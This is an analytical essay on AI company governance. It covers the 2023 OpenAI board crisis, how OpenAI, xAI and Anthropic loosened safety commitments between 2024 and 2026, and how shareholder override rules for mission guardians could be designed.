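On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this only minutes beforehand. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. That left four directors: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher Helen Toner, the former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo and the management scientist Tasha McCauley.

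Microsoft publicly promised to work with the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return, and other investors campaigned for him too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The director was probably right about the mission, which was to make AI safe and beneficial and did not require OpenAI to survive.

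On November 19 the board appointed a new interim chief executive and told employees that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive.

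The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Nobody had used a legal power over the directors. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It would also have been very hard for the board to counter, because losing the staff would have stopped OpenAI from building a dangerous model, but the same people could have built one at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority.

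### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Press reports at the time linked the dismissal partly to safety. Altman had reportedly released products too quickly for some directors and clashed with Toner over a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the board that took over after the crisis, and OpenAI published only a summary.

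The finding weakens the claim that OpenAI's guardians put an extreme view of the mission ahead of investors. On this account, they made the kind of personnel decision that boards of ordinary companies also make. But trust in the chief executive is hard to separate from safety at an AI company, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward.

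### Whether the guardians overreached or were overpowered

Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did too much and defeated their own aims. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in the West Bank, but Zinger got a permanent right to sell there. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom reports described as among the most concerned about safety, later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at stake.

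The guardians misjudged their position. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. OpenAI's directors dismissed a popular chief executive without first winning over the staff or the company's largest investor. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilize the company.

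But the same events may also have happened because the guardians' opponents were stronger. Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights against the wishes of the Ben & Jerry's directors. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and investors made the decision impossible to sustain. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in the *Economist* in 2024, arguing that AI companies should not govern themselves.

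| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The guardians' decision | End the Israeli license | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Their legal powers | Limited to mission, brand and charity | Full control of the operating company |
| How opponents defeated it | The owner transferred the business to the licensee | Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs |
| Time until defeat | 11 months | 5 days |
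| What happened to the guardians | All had left by early 2026, after the owner changed the rules | All but one left as part of the settlement |

OpenAI's guardians had much greater legal powers but lost much faster, so legal power alone did not decide the outcome. Unilever had to find a buyer for part of a business and defend the sale in court, while OpenAI's employees only had to sign a letter.

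The two explanations are compatible, since people can overreach and also be outmatched, but they lead to different conclusions about whether an override would have helped. At OpenAI, the threat of dismissal might have persuaded the directors to consult Microsoft first, or to leave Altman in place. That would have avoided the crisis, but if their distrust of him was justified, it would have left a serious problem uncorrected.

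At Ben & Jerry's, a shareholder override would have turned the guardians into advisers, because Unilever owned all the shares and could have met any voting threshold by itself. A supermajority requirement protects guardians only when there are several shareholders who might disagree.

If informal overrides work this well, investors may have less need for a formal one, and a legally unbreakable safeguard protects the public less than the documents suggest. But informal overrides are disruptive and unpredictable. OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff during one, and Unilever's dispute with the Ben & Jerry's directors was still unresolved when Unilever gave up the business. A safeguard without a legal override can therefore make guardians harder to defeat, though they can still lose.

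The winners also gained influence over who the next guardians would be. Magnum's changes cleared the way for new independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, and Gioino writes that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. An informal override can thus lead to capture of the guardians, even when their formal powers stay the same.

Employees would be less certain to revolt over a delayed model. In 2023 they were defending a chief executive they liked, as well as their jobs and a valuable share sale. Some might have supported a delay if the directors had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous, but neither company's guardians tested this.

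### Guardians whose missions suit investors

Investors in the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk also cannot dismiss the people in control. A charitable trust holds about 80% of Hershey's votes and elects all of the company's directors, and the trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug company's directors.

Fried and Reiter argue that these arrangements should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees need income for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs money for medical research and other good causes. Both missions depend on company profits, whereas OpenAI's may require the company to give up profits to prevent harm.

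This is a fair distinction, but it narrows the case against guardians. If secure, self-appointed guardians can run large companies for decades without a comparable crisis, a lack of accountability doesn't cause one unless the guardians also want something that costs investors a lot of money. An AI safeguard exists for the occasions when they do, so its designers can't avoid the conflict by choosing a mission that suits investors better.

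Even Hershey's interests are not perfectly aligned. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments, and the shares rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, the trustees gave up, and most of the gain disappeared. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff examined the episode in an event study, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). Nobody has offered a comparable study of Unilever.

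### What two companies can show

Two crises at two companies show that guardians whom investors cannot dismiss can fail badly, but they are very weak evidence about how often this happens. Even if only 22% of such companies ever had a crisis, two companies chosen at random would both have one about one time in twenty.

These two cases are not a random sample, either. Fried and Reiter left out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their missions suit investors, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because they have no outside investors. This makes sense for a study of conflict, but it leaves the companies where trouble was most likely. Successes are also harder to find than failures. The Waterbury factory dispute appears in Fried and Reiter's account because the directors described it in a lawsuit fourteen years later. If the directors had never fought Unilever in public, outsiders might not have known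 that the directors had ever changed its mind.

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also differ in many other ways. Ben & Jerry's sold ice cream, had a single shareholder, and chose its arrangement deliberately. OpenAI built AI, depended on staff who could easily leave, and arrived at its arrangement gradually. Any of these differences could matter more than the lack of an override.

The crises look less frequent when counted per year. Ben & Jerry's had its independent directors for about 25 years, and OpenAI has combined guardians with investors for nearly eight. Together they had two crises in about 33 years, or one every 16 or 17 years. If Anthropic faced the same risk and its override made no difference, it would still have had about an 80% chance of avoiding a crisis in the three and a half years since it set up its trust.

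## What happened where safeguards could be loosened

Critics of escape valves predict that a company will use any exit from its commitments once its rivals get close. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all loosened commitments or tried to, and competition probably contributed to most of the changes. But there is no known case in which investors outvoted a company's guardians. In most cases the company's leaders wanted the change, and the board agreed to it even though it could have refused.

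Some of the commitments were in safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies on the tests and protections they require before building or releasing dangerous models. A company's leaders can rewrite its safety framework without a shareholder vote, so it is easier to change than a charter or a trust. If companies do use escape valves under pressure, they would probably use the ones in their safety frameworks first.

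### OpenAI's profit cap and its plan to end nonprofit control

In 2019 OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps would matter only if AI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case most of the money would serve the public.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed giving investors ordinary shares and ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It said investors wanted ordinary shares before they would provide the very large sums it needed. Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". Former employees and several charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would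 stay in control.

OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which gave the nonprofit shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investors' caps had added up to $500 billion. If the company paid out $400 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $104 billion from its 26% stake. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, but would get only $1.3 trillion from its stake. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. The exchange still favors the nonprofit if OpenAI does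 moderately well, but probably costs it a great deal in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap.

The nonprofit's directors agreed to remove the cap, so it was not a formal override. It may have been an informal one, since SoftBank had made its funding conditional on the removal. Directors would have voted the same way whether they feared losing the money or thought the cap was outdated, so the vote doesn't show which reason they had.

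### xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and apparently put nothing in its place.

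For more than a year, few people outside the company seem to have noticed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer still described it as one in court filings against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. Fortune also listed it as one that month. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the filings that showed the change and accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Experts told CNBC that xAI had never published the impact reports people expect from a public benefit corporation.

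This case comes closest to owners using a legal exit, because a company can drop the status only by changing its founding documents. But xAI had no separate guardians to override. Musk was both chief executive and leading shareholder, so the person who had made the promise could also cancel it. MediaPost reports no explanation from the company.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised on April 15, 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create new kinds of risk. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

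The revision lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal group.

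OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says, in discussing rivals, that "we may adjust our requirements". Critics focused on that line, as Fortune (2025) reported. The conditions attached to it make the exception much narrower than the line suggests when quoted alone, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. And if several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. For example, if two careful companies' safeguards scored 8 and 9 out of ten and a careless company's scored 3, both careful companies could drop to just above 3. Each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk because people could already get a dangerous model elsewhere, but the two changes together might add a lot.

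Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves largely open how much assurance OpenAI needs.

Still, writing an exit into a policy is different from using it. OpenAI has to announce any use, so it could not secretly lower its requirements this way without breaking its own rules. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected race pressure and wanted to be able to respond to it.

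### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

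Anthropic withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in AI safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the future protections loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

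Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither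 promise applies if even one serious rival is careless.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy therefore have opposite defaults when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

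Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure for version 3.0, the trustees could comment but had no veto, and shareholders had no part in the decision. The trust had been entitled to a board majority since November 2024, but the business ethics professor Kingston notes that directors it chose became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. That was seven weeks after the new policy took effect.

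Anthropic has not restored the commitment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats that the company cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if others do not. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI developers must improve their models more slowly. But Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that the only step it would take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

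In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This statement is much weaker than the 2023 commitment, which required a pause whenever protections were late, even if Anthropic remained optimistic about safety in general. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

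### Who made the changes

| Commitment | What changed | Who decided | Stated reason | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on investors' profits (2019) | Removed, October 2025 | The company and its nonprofit's directors, under pressure from an investor | Investors wanted ordinary shares | Ordinary shares for investors and a 26% stake for the nonprofit |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | Plan to end it, December 2024; dropped, May 2025 | The company and its nonprofit's directors, after talks with two attorneys general | The need for more capital | The nonprofit kept control |
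| xAI's public benefit status (2023) | Ended, May 2024 | xAI; nobody has reported who voted | None reported | Apparently nothing |
| OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous models | Exit added, April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival's careless release could limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve | The same safeguards, which OpenAI may lower on certain conditions |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause (2023) | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Under the policy's procedure, the board, on a proposal from management | Unclear tests, little regulation, and rivals who might not pause | Public goals, risk reports and promises that depend on rivals |

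None of these is a clear case of people overriding guardians by legal means. xAI had no separate guardians, and in the other cases the people responsible for a commitment changed it themselves or agreed to the change.

Removing shareholder overrides would therefore not have prevented the changes. Even if Anthropic's shareholders had never had any power over the trust, the board could still have withdrawn the pause commitment, because the policy left that decision to the board. Critics who want to abolish the override are trying to protect guardians from investors, but that protection doesn't help when guardians agree with management or when a decision doesn't require their consent.

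The plan to end nonprofit control of OpenAI is the only one of these changes that a company announced and then abandoned. OpenAI dropped it after talks with the two attorneys general. But OpenAI still removed its profit cap in a restructuring that the same officials reviewed. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that requiring somebody else's agreement to change a commitment sometimes protects it.

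The override could have had some influence without a vote if Anthropic's trustees kept quiet about the pause commitment because they feared what shareholders would do to the trust. Nobody has published what the trustees said when the company consulted them, so this is possible. But using the override would have taken an enormous majority of shareholders, and the trustees may have found the argument for the change convincing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

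### Whether competition caused the changes

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, points out that each time Anthropic weakened its policy, its valuation was higher than the time before. Version 3.0 of the policy appeared in the month that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because the valuation rose so steadily that almost any change would have coincided with a new high. The essay's evidence from safety ratings is more useful. SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the revision of October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, yet investors kept paying more for the shares. The low ratings evidently did Anthropic little harm, though that doesn't show that investors wanted weaker commitments.

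A better question is whether a company would have made the same change without rivals. Anthropic would still have had unreliable tests and been unable to stop the best state attackers, but it could have paused until the science improved. The pause would have been expensive, but it would not have left less careful companies in the lead, the risk Anthropic gave as its main reason for withdrawing the commitment. So if its explanation is sincere, competition was necessary for the change. But a company that mostly wanted more revenue could have given the same explanation, and the published record isn't enough to tell which motive Anthropic had.

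OpenAI's clause about rivals is a response to competition, since it would have no purpose without other developers. OpenAI added the clause before any release had triggered it, so the expectation of a race was enough to prompt it.

OpenAI's profit cap is a mixed case. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had suited a time when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not a time with many strong companies. The more immediate cause was that an investor wanted the cap gone. Without rivals, OpenAI could have grown more slowly on less money and might have been able to refuse, so competition probably made the investor's condition harder to resist. But large investors dislike limits on their profits in any market, so competition doesn't fully explain the cap's removal.

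At xAI, competition may have coincided with the change without causing it. Public benefit status hardly limits how fast a company can release models, so dropping it gave xAI little competitive advantage. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, and its new investors may have preferred an ordinary company. xAI may equally have wanted to avoid the yearly reports.

Companies under race pressure have also kept promises they could have dropped. In May 2025 Anthropic implemented the protections its policy required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The race was already intense, and the board had the same power to rewrite the policy as it did nine months later. Anthropic says it managed this at a reasonable cost, whereas it thought some later requirements might be impossible. This fits the more limited prediction that companies use an exit when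 keeping a commitment becomes very burdensome. It also fits the earlier illustration, in which a block survives only while it is less burdensome than an override.

Examples like this are probably underrepresented, because a company that keeps a promise attracts much less attention than one that breaks it. All the changes described here drew attention because somebody loosened a commitment or tried to.

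### Changes that corrected mistakes

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, and some of the revisions fixed real defects. The original required comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed its researchers to test often instead of testing well, so in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped some fixed technical rules, such as one on how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities, because new research could make them obsolete. The same revision added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, which the first version lacked. If the 2023 text had been unalterable, Anthropic would have been stuck with a bad testing schedule and no threshold for one of the most serious risks.

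These corrections support the case for being able to change a safeguard, but they support an override less strongly, because Anthropic made them through its ordinary procedure and did not have to overrule anyone.

It is often hard to tell a correction from a loosening. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the next level of models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state. It put that level's protections into effect the same month, so it looks as if the company lowered a requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic argued, reasonably but perhaps also conveniently, that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk.

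Definitions can shift in the same way. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had probably doubled the rate of progress from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The newer wording is more precise. But if progress had already sped up for other reasons, a model could need to be more powerful to meet the new definition, and the promises to delay would then apply later.

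### Anthropic's unused override

Anthropic's shareholders are not known to have used their override since the company set up the trust in 2023. They have not abolished the trust, which elected a director in April 2026 and still held its special share when the company filed its registration statement in October. A smaller amendment would have been harder to detect, because the trust agreement was still unpublished that month.

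The lack of a vote could mean that the safeguard works, since shareholders have no reason to organize against sensible trustees. It could also mean that the trustees avoid conflict, or that they have angered shareholders who cannot reach the required majority.

So the lack of an override is very weak evidence about whether a trust works well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trust that works well has a 95% chance of going three years without an override, and a trust whose members avoid conflict has a 99% chance. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of trust equally likely should still give the first a 49% chance after three years without an override.

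The trustees' use of their powers is somewhat more informative. They took about 17 months to appoint the board majority they were entitled to, and lost it within weeks when Jay Kreps resigned. Trustees determined to restrain the company would probably have moved faster. But suitable directors are hard to find, and trustees who trusted the existing board may have seen no need to hurry.

Much better evidence would be a decision by the trustees that cost shareholders a lot of money and that shareholders then left alone. No such decision is publicly known, but version 3.0 of the policy could lead to one. It requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If the trustees refused, shareholders would have to tolerate a costly decision or resist it. However, the board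 could remove the requirement beforehand, and would only have to consult the trust.

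## Who must agree to an override

Two attorneys general who owned no part of OpenAI helped keep its nonprofit in control, whereas Anthropic's board could withdraw the pause commitment without anyone else's agreement. Override rules raise the same issue, because a high voting threshold protects guardians only if some voters have a reason to side with them.

### What each group knows and wants

| Group | What it knows best | What it could gain from a looser mission | How someone might capture it |
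|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Revenue, costs and competitors | A higher share price and, for suppliers, more sales | By buying up votes, though most investors want profit anyway |
| Founders | Models, test results and plans | Wealth and a freer hand | Through their need for investors' money |
| Employees | Problems inside the company | Wealth and safer jobs | Through pay, promotion and loyalty to managers |
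| Guardians | The mission, and what the company tells them | No money at Anthropic; more for charity at OpenAI | Through friendly appointments and selective information |
| Outside bodies | Law and procedure | Local jobs, taxes or political credit | Through lobbying |

Some investors have several reasons to oppose a delay. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. If trustees delayed a model and the company needed fewer chips, Broadcom could lose as a seller, a lender and a shareholder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delay that reduced revenue might therefore put the company's financing at risk without any investor voting.

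A pension fund that owns shares in most large companies would lose money if AI damaged the rest of the economy. If it also owned shares in Anthropic's rivals, it would gain little when one AI company took customers from another. Such a fund might judge an override better than somebody who owned only Anthropic shares. But large funds vote at thousands of companies a year, often by general guidelines, and few have staff who could assess a dangerous model.

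The founders can read the test results themselves, but the guardians are supposed to check the founders' plans, so requiring the founders' consent does little to stop an override they want. Their financial interest may shrink with time. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. A founder who did this would have less reason to weaken the mission for money, but might still weaken it to protect their own plans. Founders may also be able to keep the votes on shares they give to charity, since Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

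A company could also require shareholders to win the support of a minority of the guardians, such as two of five trustees, before they could act. Dissent from trustees who had seen the same information as the majority would be some evidence that the majority was wrong. The requirement would work poorly if the trustees chose like-minded successors. The founders' involvement in selecting the first trustees could have a similar effect. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that their involvement might either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

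### How the founders' share changes a vote

Published accounts do not establish that a general vote that includes the Class F share can override Anthropic's trust, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose an override needs a fraction T of all votes, and the founders cast their 50.1% in favor. The Class A shareholders have the other 49.9%, and the proportion of them who must agree is

**(T − 50.1%) ÷ 49.9%.**

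If the founders vote against a proposal, it cannot pass. If they cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome.

| How the founders vote | Class A votes needed for two thirds | Class A votes needed for 75% | Class A votes needed for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 33% | 50% | 70% |
| No majority either way | 67% | 75% | 85% |
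| Against | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Under a two-thirds requirement, founders who wanted an override would need only a third of the Class A votes. They own about a seventh of the Class A stock themselves, so they would need 22% of outsiders' votes to reach two thirds, and 65% to reach 85%.

If the founders split, the required Class A vote rises, but they lose their veto. An investor who wanted to end the trust against the founders' wishes could therefore do so without the support of four of the seven, by preventing any four from agreeing and then winning 85% of the Class A votes.

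Anthropic warns Class A shareholders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. That is true of ordinary votes, which the founders can win alone. If a vote needed 85%, however, just over 30% of the Class A votes could block the founders. A high threshold therefore gives outsiders a power they otherwise lack, but only to keep the safeguard in place.

The effect of turnout depends on how the 85% is measured. If it is a share of all existing votes, every shareholder who doesn't vote has in effect voted no. Even with the founders and every Class A vote cast in favor, the override would fail if fewer than 70% of the Class A votes were cast. If the 85% is a share of the votes cast, shareholders who don't vote have no effect, and a small organized group has much more influence.

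### Non-voting shares and large holders

Taking votes from one shareholder gives more weight to the others. Suppose there were no founders' share and every Anthropic share carried one vote. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, would fall just short of blocking an override that needs 85% of the votes, and Amazon and Google together, with 28%, could block it easily. If their shares carry no votes, the other 72% of the stock has all the votes. Holders of 61% of the company can then pass an override, and a single investor with 11% of the company has more than 15% of the votes and can block one.

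Because these shares are non-voting, two of the shareholders with the most business at stake cannot vote on an override. That probably helps the mission, though it also excludes investors who understand AI better than most. Google's interests are unusually mixed, because it develops competing models and might gain from a delay at Anthropic that cost other shareholders money.

If Amazon and Google sold all their shares to unaffiliated buyers, those shares would gain votes, and the founders' portion of the Class A stock would shrink from a seventh to roughly a tenth. If only Class A votes counted toward ending the trust, the founders would then need more votes from other shareholders to stop it.

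A company could also limit the power of large holders by giving them fewer votes per share. For example, if it counted the square root of each holding, somebody with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes between them. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a milder version in a railroad's charter in 1977. However, a large holder can avoid the limit by spreading its shares among many companies or friends. Under the square-root rule, dividing 10,000 shares among a hundred friendly owners would increase their votes tenfold.

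### Separate votes by class

Anthropic's charter once let shareholders approve changes to the trust's terms through separate votes by class, and from November 2025 the founders' class had to reach 75%. If the seven founders had equal holdings, five of them held only 71% of their class, so any two could block a change by this route. Under the Class F arrangement, four founders can cast the whole 50.1% even if the other three disagree. The Class F share made the founders stronger as a group but may have weakened a founder who disagreed with the others.

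Outsiders could not confirm even this much. loops found that the charter took its definition of "Founders" from a voting agreement that the company had not published.

Separate votes give small classes a lot of power. If a class holds 4% of the company and half of it must agree, owners of 2% of the company can block the change. This can protect a minority, but it also lets someone who wants an override win the class's vote by buying 2% of the company, which is much easier than buying half.

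Going public can also reduce the number of groups that must consent to an override. Preferred stock normally turns into common stock at that point, so early investors who once had to agree separately may then vote with everyone else, unless the charter replaces their class vote.

### Employee votes as a check

Before the offering, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) carried a Reuters report that employees would receive special shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Under the final terms, employees can help overrule the trust on its designated director.

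Requiring employees to approve any shareholder override by vote could also protect the trust. Employees may know that a model failed a test, or that managers rushed a test, long before investors do. A majority of employees would also be harder to persuade in private than four founders.

Employees may feel pressure to approve an override because they often own ordinary shares and depend on managers for their jobs. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit board in 2023. A company could reduce these pressures by holding a secret ballot and giving each person one vote. If votes were weighted by shares, an early engineer with a million shares would have as many votes as a thousand new employees with a thousand shares each. The rules would also have to settle whether managers and people hired just before the ballot may vote, since managers decide whom to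 hire.

An employee vote would be a weak check on an override that made everyone at the company richer. It would be a stronger check on one that outside investors wanted and employees distrusted, such as a plan to remove the trustees and then sell the company.

### Why different interests matter more than a higher threshold

Raising the threshold for an override makes both justified and wrongful overrides harder. Requiring a second group to agree can work better if that group's decision depends on whether the guardians were right.

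Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 disputes arise over guardians' decisions, and that the guardians are wrong in 20 and right in 80. Investors vote to override 90% of the wrong decisions and 80% of the right ones, because both kinds cost them money. An independent body with no financial interest agrees to override 80% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. Neither group's vote influences the other's.

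| Who must agree | Errors corrected, out of 20 | Sound decisions overridden, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 18 | 64 |
| Investors, with a threshold that halves their success | 9 | 32 |
| Investors and employees who vote exactly as investors do | 18 | 64 |
| Investors and one independent body | 14 | 13 |
| Investors and two independent bodies | 12 | 3 |
| Any two of those three | 19 | 24 |

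The higher threshold prevents half of the wrongful overrides but also half of the corrections. Requiring an independent body to agree prevents four fifths of the wrongful overrides and only a fifth of the corrections. Requiring employees to agree as well has no effect if they think like investors. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the general point in *Veto Players* (2002) that another party with a veto has no effect if its preferences already lie within the range of the existing parties' preferences.

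Whether an override rule does more good than harm depends on how much harm a wrongful override does compared with the harm a correction prevents. If the two are equal, both rules that require investors and independent bodies all to agree do more good than harm. The rule with two independent bodies continues to do so until a wrongful override does about 4.5 times as much harm as a correction prevents. At twenty times as much, every rule in the table is worse than having no override. People who expect AI to be extremely dangerous can therefore accept that separate consent is the best design for an override and still prefer to have none.

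The gain also disappears if the second group is not really independent. An official who relies on the company for information, or trustees of another foundation that needs the company's donations, may agree with investors almost every time.

### When several vetoes produce deadlock

Every additional veto makes a justified override less likely. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that as more people must agree to a decision, each person has less to fear from the others' decisions, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort.

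Deadlock is most likely when the groups disagree about the facts or want different replacements. Suppose everybody agrees that a trust's terms are obsolete. Investors might want to abolish the trust, employees might want to elect the trustees, and a regulator might want stricter terms. No proposal satisfies all three, so the obsolete terms stay.

A group whose consent is required can also demand something in return. Founders might support a sensible reform only if it extended their own control, and employees might ask for more shares. The more valuable the change, the more these groups can demand, so even an override that everyone considers justified could require concessions that weaken the mission.

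Deadlock does no harm if it preserves a safeguard that works, but it is much worse when guardians are captured or a trust has become useless. It can also give power over the company to someone neither side chose. Delaware courts can appoint a custodian when a divided company can't function, and in 2015 a judge ordered the sale of the translation company TransPerfect because its two founders could not run it together. A dispute over a trust would rarely stop a whole company from operating, but it might if it left the board unable to act.

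Letting any two of three groups approve an override avoids many deadlocks. In the illustration, this rule corrected more errors than the investors did alone, but it also allowed more wrongful overrides than a rule requiring all three groups to agree. Anthropic's rule for a split among its founders also guarantees a result, but it gives the decision to the other shareholders, who have the clearest financial interest in it. A tie-breaker with nothing to gain from the outcome would be better for a mission safeguard.

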